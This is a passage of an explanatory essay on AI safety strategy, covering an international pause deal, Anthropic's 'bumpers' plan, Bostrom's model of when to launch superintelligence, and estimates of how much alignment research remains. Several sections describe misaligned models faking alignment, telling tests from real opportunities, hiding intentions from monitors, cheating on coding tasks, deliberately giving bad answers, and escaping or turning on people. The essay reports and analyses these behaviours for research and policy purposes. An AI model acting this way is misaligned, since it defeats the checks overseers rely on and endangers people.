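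If the deal collapsed, the result could be worse than an ordinary race. Countries would have kept building data centres, so they might resume racing with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. Under the proposal, each side would therefore be able to destroy the chips the other had installed since the deal, either through a kill switch or by attacking data centres in third countries. For example, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war.

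That would deal with the extra chips but not the extra knowledge. Companies would have published their research for years, so both countries would start the new race with better algorithms than before.

The 50% figure is also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions. If half of all deals collapsed and returned the world to those conditions, the risk from collapse alone would be more than 25%. His estimate could be right if most failures only weakened the deal, or if the research done before a collapse made the next race much safer. Otherwise, his estimate is too low or applies only if the deal survives.

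### Whether governments would agree to it

A more immediate problem is that no government is trying to do this. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed for the good of humanity. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience probably won't listen.

The authors are not optimistic about the politics either. According to 80,000 Hours, they give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports their odds as 3–15%, and says they consider Plan D the most likely, at 25–50%.

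Mowshowitz replies that political limits can change quickly in a crisis. In January 2020, hardly anybody would have believed that governments were about to close most businesses and tell people to stay at home. But the pandemic was already killing people when governments acted. A misaligned AI might give no such warning, or give it too late.

Kokotajlo draws a more hopeful comparison with the Second World War in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union had been practically enemies, but they coordinated constantly against Germany, even while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. He also thinks countries have a stronger reason to limit AI than they had to limit nuclear weapons, because a country's own AI might turn on it, but this argument will persuade only leaders who believe that risk is real.

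China would also need to accept the terms. One critic Mowshowitz cites thinks China might agree to equality with the United States, but never to a deal that kept it permanently behind. Others expect the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, the two governments would not sign any deal.

Ngo thinks the authors pay too much attention to this rivalry. He expects AI to cause so much disruption at home that both governments may want to be careful for their own reasons, and he worries that describing the situation as a race helps make it one. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this approach, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Since Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances, he expects that slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. He suggests, for example, requiring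 companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, which would leave only 20% for research and development.

The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A very well, but he doesn't expect them to solve it in time.

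## The view that alignment can keep pace, or that only a short delay is worth its cost

People oppose a long delay for two different reasons. Some researchers think developers can align each new model as they build it, so they see little need to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that the risk may be high but argues that waiting would also lead to deaths, because a superintelligence might have saved many of the people who die of old age and disease in the meantime.

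### Why alignment might keep pace

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who expects current methods to be enough, told Transformer that models now understand human values "fairly innately". Researchers once had good reason to doubt that this would happen, because many of the most impressive systems of the 2010s learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what people care about. Language models learn a good deal of this from human writing. That is why Anthropic can guide Claude with a written constitution, which would be useless if the model had no idea what "harmless" meant.

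An AI can understand human values without having them, just as a con man can understand honesty without being honest. But developers no longer have to explain those values from scratch, which used to look like a large part of the problem.

Garriga-Alonso also thinks developers will get many attempts. A failure would be final only if a new model could suddenly overpower everyone, and he doesn't expect any single model to gain that kind of advantage. Large models are very expensive to train, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth. Jan Leike of Anthropic concludes that developers can improve their safeguards a little with each model.

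This is a direct answer to Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try. If capabilities grow smoothly, the first system that people can't stop will be only slightly stronger than the last one they could, and most of what they learned from the weaker system should still apply. But behaviour can change suddenly even when capabilities don't. A dishonest accountant who gets a small promotion every year might steal nothing until he becomes responsible for checking his own books. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more options, including hiding what they do. He puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

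David Dalrymple puts the chance of human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%. He thinks current models are more aligned than he expected, which makes him optimistic about using trustworthy models to monitor stronger ones. His figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so if he is right, even a very long delay could reduce the risk by at most five to eight percentage points. That would still be a large reduction. Transformer points out that a 5% risk is higher than some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

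Ryan Greenblatt, who wants a slowdown, agrees that simple forms of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected. But he thinks many methods will start to break down once models are far more capable than people. Leike concedes much the same in his remark about "easy mode", and his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment methods, agrees. The case that alignment can keep pace is therefore much stronger for roughly human-level AI than for superintelligence.

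### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, published in 2025, is a plan for aligning early AGI by trial and error. It is named after the barriers that keep children's bowling balls out of the gutters, so that even a bad throw hits some pins. Anthropic similarly wants to catch and correct misaligned models, even if nobody knows how to get alignment right on the first attempt.

Developers would start with a model trained to predict text, then train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points they would audit it with many methods at once. They might look for hidden aims in its internal workings, try to provoke it into misbehaving, or prompt it in ways that take it out of its usual assistant role.

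If they found a warning sign, such as a model that only pretended to be aligned, they would look for a cause like badly labelled data or a task that rewarded cheating. They would then go back to an earlier stage of training, fix the fault and try again, until the warning signs stopped. If their attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment seemed intractable.

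Once a model passed, they would start using it for their own research and release it to customers, but they would keep monitoring it. If they then saw a serious warning sign, they would go back to looking for the cause and retrain.

Anthropic had already done a small version of this with Claude 3.7. Tests on partly trained versions showed that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and the developers adjusted its training. This reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

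The plan depends on the hypotheses that developers will probably need only a fairly small number of attempts before the warning signs stop, and that a model that no longer shows them will very likely be aligned. Anthropic isn't certain of either hypothesis, and applies them only to AI at roughly the level of human experts.

The argument for the second hypothesis is that a misaligned model would have to fool many different tests at once. It would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and any internal activity researchers could interpret. It would also have to tell real opportunities to misbehave from artificial ones, without being much cleverer than the people checking its work. Anthropic doesn't think any single test is reliable, but expects about half a dozen good ones to be enough.

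If six tests each missed a third of dangerous models, and their failures were independent, only about one dangerous model in 700 would pass them all. But several tests might fail for the same reason. For example, a model that could tell when people were testing it might pass every test that relied on its behaviour.

Anthropic also reported that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. This offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic might not know about a model that had fooled all the tests.

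### What would show that the bumpers don't work

If the first hypothesis is false, developers should notice, because their attempts will keep failing. They could easily miss that the second is false, because the model would look fine.

Anthropic therefore proposes testing the checks themselves. Researchers who know exactly what the checks are would deliberately train a misaligned model to pass them and then take an action that looks harmful but is fake. If they succeeded, the checks would need improving, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in far more ways than the researchers could try.

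The checks also become less trustworthy as developers repeat the process. Suppose, for illustration, that the checks catch 99% of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If half of all training attempts produced an aligned model, only about 1% of the models that passed would be misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produced an aligned model, about half of the models that passed would be misaligned. Developers should therefore be suspicious of a success that follows a long run of failures. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent and varied checks might safely repeat the process thousands of times, but a handful of attempts could be too many with only two or three checks.

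Anthropic expects both hypotheses to start failing when AI reasons substantially better than people. Existing training methods may then stop working, and a model may get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. By then, Anthropic hopes to have trustworthy AIs that can do research at about human level and help with the rest of the problem. The plan is meant to reach that point, so its intermediate aim is much the same as Plan A's.

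The plan might also be slow if developers have to throw away much of an expensive training run after every failed attempt. In that case, Anthropic says, it would work only if competitors and regulators let developers take as long as they needed. Warning signs will often be ambiguous, because a mistake and a deliberate act can look the same. Anthropic thinks that how thoroughly a developer investigates should depend partly on whether others are already taking greater risks. This makes sense for each company, but if they all reason this way, they will all investigate less.

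Anthropic says that solving alignment definitively could easily take many years, and that it can't count on having that long. Someone could agree that bumpers are the best plan for a company in a race and still think that governments should stop the race.

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His argument doesn't require alignment to be easy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too unless somebody finds a way to stop ageing.

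He makes the comparison from a "person-affecting" standpoint, counting only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, human extinction is terrible because it would kill more than eight billion people, and the loss of all the people who might have lived later doesn't make it worse.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence is aligned, it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If it is misaligned, it kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if:

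*(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

### How long he would wait

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Developers could also wait until the risk was lower. To account for this option, Bostrom also assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as alignment research progresses, and that about one person in forty dies each year until the launch.

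Suppose the risk of dying in the launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year reduces it to 45%, which raises each person's chance of surviving the launch by five percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so these deaths offset only about 1.25 points of the gain, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

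The benefit of waiting shrinks as the risk falls. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%. Another year would reduce it by just under two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die of ordinary causes in that year, so this is the best time to launch. People would live for another 910 years on average, compared with 700 if developers launched immediately. But about a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died during the wait.

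More generally, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to:

*(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). For a starting risk of 50%, the table shows Bostrom's waits and the remaining risks that follow from his formula.

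| How much the risk falls each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch, while rates in between favour the longest waits. If the risk falls by only 1% in the first year, waiting gains half a percentage point and loses 1.25 points, so people might as well launch immediately. If it falls by 90% a year, there is hardly any risk left to remove after two years.

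A higher starting risk also justifies a longer wait, because more of the people who die during the wait would have been killed by an immediate launch anyway. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years. If it stays at 99%, it is best never to launch.

Bostrom also tries other assumptions. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best wait in the 10% case grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. All the variants he tabulates for this case give waits between about 4 and 13 years. But when the risk falls by only 1% a year, caring less about later years increases the wait from nothing to 29 years, and adding the better life after launch brings it back to nothing. The advice to launch immediately when progress is slow therefore depends on how people value the distant future.

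The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait, because it gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next ten. With realistic death rates that rise as today's population ages, the best wait in the 10% case would be roughly 15 to 20 years, about twice as long as Bostrom calculates.

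### Why he would hurry and then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's examples, AGI is already available, and the risk that it kills everyone falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best choice in his model is to pause for 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends, and then launch with a risk of about 26%.

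The same reasoning can favour reaching AGI sooner and then pausing, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally take five years to arrive, and the risk starts at 50% and would fall by only 5% a year before then. The best choice would be to build AGI now, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

He chose these rates to illustrate the idea and did not base them on measurements. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect researchers to learn much less from the finished system, because it might behave well until it was strong enough to take control. The model also places all the danger from misalignment at launch, which leaves out the possibility that the system escapes while researchers are studying it.

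Bostrom adds safety tests in a later version, where developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. He points out that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Competition makes even Bostrom's short pause difficult. He likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to work on safety, because this needs no regulator and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says present leads are only a few months, and a pause of 1.3 years would be about twice as long as the seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. A developer would therefore need its rivals to pause as well. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

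He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move into secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent.

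### Whether only living people should count

Bostrom's critics object most to his leaving out future generations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that, by his reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom replied that it is worth working out what the person-affecting standpoint implies because it could be part of a more complicated moral view, though he wasn't defending it as the correct one. He had already written several papers that give great weight to future generations. He also said that voters and governments seldom care much about people who might live thousands of years from now.

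The commenter answered that caring less about future people isn't the same as being indifferent to extinction, and that almost any politician would be appalled to learn that everyone was about to become infertile, even if everyone now alive would have a happy life. Someone else defended Bostrom by citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly.

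Even modest concern for future generations can change the answer. One reader used Bostrom's model to calculate the longest wait people would accept if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity safer. With a starting risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and people who waited that long could still expect to live for about another thousand years. Every wait in Bostrom's main table grew by at least four years. The longest acceptable wait may not be the best one, but the result suggests that Bostrom's short delays depend on giving future people almost no weight.

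### What living people want

Jan Kulveit objected that the model leaves out much of what existing people care about, including their children's happiness, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel out. This is a fair answer about families, but it doesn't work for the wish that humanity should survive, because hardly anyone wants the opposite. Bostrom said that wish belonged in a separate analysis, which he has not yet done.

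Another commenter pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to definitely killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy would rise, and that he doesn't claim a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress.

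In the model, everyone who survives gets the new medicine. If only rich people could afford it, the average gain would be far smaller and the risk would be harder to justify.

The benefits might also come from something safer than superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that if people became confident of getting a treatment that greatly slowed ageing, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is. He replied that research on ageing has made slow progress so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considers this another reason to pause as late as possible, though it could equally be a reason to make that pause longer. Under Plan A, for example, expert-level AIs could work on medicine for years before anyone built a superintelligence. Bostrom cautions that clinical trials would still take time.

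### Who should decide

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's lives. He wouldn't require unanimous consent, because that would amount to a ban. He doubts that developers would get even majority consent, because he expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing that they would accept more.

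In the online discussion, Bostrom gave a partial answer to a similar point. He said that a surgical patient makes the final decision, but working out the risks and benefits beforehand is still useful. He expects that whoever decides about superintelligence will probably not do so in the fairest or most legitimate way, and he wants to know what different people should hope for.

Bostrom's analysis implies that old and seriously ill people should generally want an earlier launch, because they may not live to see a later one, while young and healthy people can wait for a lower risk. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. Häggström's vote might therefore divide people by age and health, and the winning side would be choosing a risk of death for the others.

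Häggström also thinks Bostrom has given himself a "deniability clause" that lets him make recklessness look reasonable and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he also sums up its possible practical meaning in a memorable slogan. Kulveit expected people to repeat the slogan and the surgery analogy without the qualifications, and Bostrom admitted this was plausible. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, introduced the paper by quoting its abstract, which mentions the person-affecting standpoint but not that Bostrom doesn't fully endorse it.

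## How much research is left, and how much of it must be done in sequence

Bostrom had to make up his figures for how quickly alignment research reduces the risk. To replace them with estimates, somebody would have to work out how much research the problem needs, how much people have already done, and how much of the rest they could do at the same time.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a diagram that shows the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose answer a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Olah also drew curves for how likely different groups think each level is. His curve for Anthropic peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a smaller peak around impossible.

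Evan Hubinger still holds roughly that view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that alignment would be at the trivial or steam-engine level if developers only had to train away bad behaviour that people can detect. But he thinks researchers have seen little evidence against the Apollo level. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could be close.

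People don't agree on what the labels on Olah's scale mean. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even this level of difficulty would probably be fatal. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he left out the brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. AI developers who forgot something equally important might not get another try. One reader objected that the scale is about total effort, and that its axis could be labelled in person-hours. If so, alignment could take no more work than the steam engine did and still go fatally wrong.

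### Person-years for each label

Roger Dearnaley's *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) treats the scale as a measure of effort and tries to put numbers on it. He got the counts by asking Anthropic's Claude, and for alignment also OpenAI's ChatGPT, for rough estimates, made mostly by searching the web.

| Task | Estimated person-years | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
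| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000–60,000 in all | 55 years so far |
| Alignment | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years so far |

Solving P versus NP may take about as much work as making steam engines safe did, and far less than the Apollo program. It comes after Apollo on the scale because it needs new ideas, which money can't easily buy and few people can look for.

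The range for alignment is wide partly because the models' estimates differed. One of Claude's estimates was 5,300–8,700 person-years, while one of ChatGPT's was 12,000–26,000. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the difference, and wondered whether one of the models was giving a bad answer on purpose. He combined the lowest and highest figures from all the estimates that used his preferred definition, and added some related work on how language models learn.

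The comparisons also mix different kinds of work. Boiler inspectors account for about two-thirds of the person-years in steam-engine safety. The remaining science and engineering come to only 2,600–9,500 person-years, which alignment researchers may well have matched already. For rocketry, Dearnaley couldn't separate safety from the rest, so he counted the whole effort of getting people to the Moon.

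Dearnaley then asked how far each field had got after the same amount of work as alignment has had. Steam-engine safety had received 3,600 person-years of work by about 1870, when engineers had safety valves and much of the physics, but most of the testing and inspection was still to come. It was almost finished by 27,000 person-years. Rocketry reached 3,600 person-years in about 1945, when German V-2 missiles had already hit London, and 27,000 in about 1954, when most informed people would have said a Moon landing was at least decades away. Dearnaley thinks alignment is less finished than steam-engine safety was and further along than rocketry was, so he expects its difficulty to lie between theirs.

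The history of rocketry shows why it is risky to turn such comparisons into dates. On these figures, engineers in 1954 had done less than 1% of the work that led to the Moon landing, which came only 15 years later. They did the rest that quickly because the American government, which was racing the Soviet Union, was willing to pay for millions of person-years.

### How much is done

Dearnaley estimates that alignment is about 10% done, though he says this is a gut feeling. He raises the estimate to perhaps 20% if he leaves out the painstaking work that AI systems might soon be able to help with. He is fairly sure it isn't 40%.

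Dearnaley is optimistic mainly because the field has become more orderly. Many alignment researchers used to work on ideas that their colleagues quietly thought were pointless, and funders called this a portfolio of bets. He thinks researchers now have standard methods and tools, and some theories that make correct predictions about language models. But he expects a long final stage, in which people know roughly what to do and have to keep reducing the chance of failure until it is low enough to bet humanity's future on the result.

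A reader of *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* pointed out that a person-year of research achieves more now than it did in the 1800s, because researchers have better tools and share their results faster. Dearnaley replied that his 10% already allows for this, since he based it mostly on the last five years of progress. That is a fair defence of the 10%, but the reader's objection still applies to the comparison with steam engines. If one modern researcher does the work of several Victorians, alignment has had more effective effort than the table suggests, and has made less progress relative to that effort.

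If 3,600–27,000 person-years are 10% of the job, the whole job would take 36,000–270,000. Like Dearnaley's conclusion, this puts alignment above steam-engine safety and far below Apollo. But it doesn't independently support his conclusion, because both the estimate and the conclusion depend on his impression of how far the field has got. Someone who expects most current methods to fail on superintelligence would say much less than 10% of the work is done, however many person-years it has taken.

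### How many people work on it

Dearnaley's counts draw heavily on Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on related policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. He looked at each organisation's website, LinkedIn page and publications, then made an intuitive guess at its headcount. He put Anthropic at 40 technical researchers, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15.

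If each organisation on McAleese's lists had always had its present staff, they would have done about 2,900 person-years of technical work and 2,400 of other work by 2025. This overstates the early years, because DeepMind certainly didn't start with 30 safety researchers in 2010. But McAleese may have missed many people. Readers thought his figures for the big companies were too low. One noticed that he had sharply raised his estimates for past years, and calculated that if this pattern continued, he might be undercounting the present field by 50–100%.

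So the low end of Dearnaley's range is plausible, but the high end is harder to believe. If the field has always grown by 20% a year, 27,000 person-years of past work would imply about 4,900 full-time workers today, more than four times as many as McAleese found.

Some of the missing people are probably academics with no connection to the organisations he listed. The three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 101 papers on AI safety in 2023 and 744 in 2025, according to a count that used a language model to classify titles and abstracts. Of the 2026 papers whose full text was available, only about one in six had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. But the count includes a lot of work on jailbreaks and other attacks that may have little to do with superintelligence.

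The number of technical safety researchers has been growing by about 21% a year. One of McAleese's readers compared this with AI capabilities research, which seemed to be growing by 30–40%. At those rates, safety researchers would become a smaller share of the field every year.

### Whether the field will finish in time

Dearnaley uses a growth rate of 20% a year to project the field's progress over five years. The number of researchers would be about 2.5 times as large. If the field has always grown at that rate, its total completed work also grows by 20% a year, so alignment would go from 10% done to 25%.

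If growth in the number of researchers rose to 50% a year, there would be 7.6 times as many after five years. But most of them would have joined too recently to have done much, so the total work would rise only about fourfold, and alignment would be 40% done. The table also shows two other growth rates and how long solving alignment would take at each.

| Growth in researchers each year | Researchers after five years | Share done after five years | Time to finish |
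|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same as now | 19% | 49 years |
| 20% | 2.5 times as many | 25% | 13 years |
| 50% | 7.6 times as many | 40% | 7–8 years |
| 100% | 32 times as many | 92% | 5 years |

The number of person-years cancels out of this calculation, so the result is the same whether people have spent 3,600 or 27,000. The result depends heavily on how much of the work is already done. If alignment is 20% done, 20% annual growth would finish it in about nine years instead of 13. If it is 2% done, the same growth would take more than 21 years.

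Dearnaley assumes that superintelligence is perhaps 5–20 years away, so on his figures the research could finish well before or well after it arrives. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives within about a year, as Lifland and colleagues forecast in November, alignment would be only 12% done by then, up from 10%.

Faster growth looks possible. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, rose from 460 for the summer of 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later, and Dearnaley says the standard of applicants has been rising too. He thinks a lack of money limits the field more than a lack of candidates or mentors. Some technology start-ups have grown by 50% or more a year for several years, though with difficulty.

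A field that doubled every year would need about 35,000 full-time workers within five years, starting from McAleese's 1,100. Many would be beginners, but the calculation assumes they would do as much as the people who trained them. It also assumes researchers can always divide up the remaining work.

### Soares's serial years

Nate Soares of MIRI gives an example in which adding people can't speed up some of the research. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, for example with 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year parts. Different people can work on the four parts at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years.

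In this example, researchers have just enough time to solve alignment if AGI is 26 years away. If AGI arrives two years sooner, they will run out of time even if they have finished all 900 years of the parallel work. They could already have spent far more person-years than the whole problem needs and still be decades from solving it.

Soares invented the numbers and says his real view is more complicated. He was arguing against people who advance AI capabilities because their work also helps alignment. Such work might gain hundreds of person-years of parallel research but lose two years of serial time, which would be a disastrous trade in his example.

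His evidence that some of the research must be done in sequence comes from the history of science and mathematics. He thinks fields often begin with concepts that are slightly wrong. A new generation learns enough from them to understand the problem, and is young enough to find a different way to look at it. If alignment needs three such rounds, they won't fit into five years, even with a large budget. Some advances may also need one person to think for a long time, as Einstein did before he arrived at general relativity.

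Some alignment research needs to be done in sequence much more than the rest. Soares thinks thousands of people could simultaneously study how existing AI systems behave. He expects the slow part to be the theory of how minds pursue goals, because researchers may have to find the right concepts before they know which questions to divide up.

If Soares is right, Bostrom's "swift to harbor" strategy of reaching AGI quickly and then pausing could fail badly. Soares agrees that many more people would probably work on alignment during such a pause, but he thinks they would mostly speed up the work that can be done in parallel, and that this work isn't what is holding the field back.

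One reader asked whether building AGI also has a serial part. If so, extra work on capabilities might not bring AGI forward by much, because most of that work would be parallel too. Soares's trade is bad only if the work shortens the time available for alignment research. But if capabilities research is easier to divide up than alignment research, adding people to both would make the timing worse, because capabilities would speed up more.

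### Why more researchers don't always help

Economists face a related problem when they forecast how quickly technology will improve. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) points out that doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper achieve no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if they can do different work and then combine the results.

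He gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's output. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. AI research has similar delays. Each step in training a model depends on the result of the previous step, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't necessarily make any one experiment finish sooner.

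These are good reasons to think every field has some limit, but they don't show that alignment has reached it. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. Alignment has a few hundred technical researchers, and if it is like most other fields, hiring more should still help a good deal.

Even if the research is easy to divide, using its results may add serial time. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* claims that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. The careful project would test its system in more depth, wait for people to approve changes and stop whenever something unexpected happened. It might also have to reject designs that worked well but nobody could understand.

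A project counts as "careful" here if it has a better than 25% chance of success, which is a very low standard. Even so, if the careless version took 14 months, the careful one would take at least seven months longer, which would use up American companies' entire lead over Chinese ones. For a three-year project, the extra time would be 18 months.

Arbital supports the claim with examples from engineering, such as some NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost about a hundred times as much per line. NASA could pay more people, so the work need not have taken a hundred times as long. But reviewers still have to wait for code to be written before they can check it. Fifty per cent seems a modest guess for a project that can't fully test its system beforehand, though nobody has measured it.

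### Whether researchers build on each other's work

Soares also thinks alignment researchers mostly don't build on one another's work. A talented newcomer tends to start a new approach instead of speeding up an existing one, so four times as many people won't finish in a quarter of the time.

Trying more approaches raises the chance that one of them is right, but it doesn't produce a solution sooner if every approach takes 25 years. If each of 20 approaches had an independent 5% chance of working, there would be a 64% chance that at least one worked. Trammell makes a similar point about diversity, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr. The odds improve much less if all the approaches share the same mistake.

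Soares's description also fits some parts of the field better than others. Some experimental work clearly does accumulate. When Owain Evans and his colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in general, teams at several leading AI companies followed up on it. Researchers also compete to work out what is wrong with model organisms other teams made.

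Another estimate is that new fields take 30–40 years to mature. When alignment would mature then depends on when the field began. Dearnaley counts from 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, so alignment would mature between 2031 and 2041. But most researchers turned to language models only in about 2023. If much of the earlier work doesn't apply to these models, the date could be as late as 2063.

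More optimistic researchers reply that people are bad at judging how far away a solution is. Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother managed it two years later. Alignment may similarly feel hopeless to the people working on it until shortly before somebody solves it.

This is a good argument against being certain that alignment will take decades, but people have also underestimated how long problems would take. According to Arbital, early AI researchers once assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer job, and it took decades. Surprises may also favour capabilities over alignment, because developers can often make an AI more capable by training it towards a higher score and keeping whatever works, without understanding why. This method is less useful for alignment, where a high score may only mean that the system has learned to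 look good.

### How to tell whether serial time is the limit

If alignment is limited mainly by work that must be done in sequence, adding researchers should barely change how quickly important results arrive. The number of safety papers rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, so if the number of researchers were the main limit, the field should be solving its main problems noticeably faster. One way to test this is to choose some open problems in advance, such as reliably detecting a model that is hiding its aims, and see whether progress on them speeds up as the field grows. This would be a better test than counting papers, because a field limited by sequential work could still produce thousands of them.

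The order of discoveries would also help show whether more money would make a difference. More money is unlikely to help much if each important result depends on a new idea from the one before and the gaps between results don't get shorter, but it probably will help if separate teams keep solving different parts of a problem and somebody then fits the parts together.

Trammell suggests a more direct test, in which researchers could give the same well-defined problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some point, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. His example is training a small language model more efficiently, but finding the hidden fault in a model organism would also work. The theory that Soares worries about is much harder to test this way, because nobody knows how to score it.

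It is also hard to learn much from the theory's slow progress so far, because so few people have worked on it. In McAleese's 2025 list, only eight of about 600 technical researchers belong to active groups in agent foundations, the usual name for mathematical work on how goal-directed minds behave. MIRI's group, which he put at ten people, closed in 2024. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026, 27 were on agent foundations, though this may understate theorists' output because they often publish elsewhere. Progress may be slow because each step depends on the one before, or because hardly anyone is working on it. Funding a few hundred more theorists to find out would be cheap compared with what the companies spend on capabilities, but the answer might take ten years.

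## How long other safety-critical fields took to become reliable

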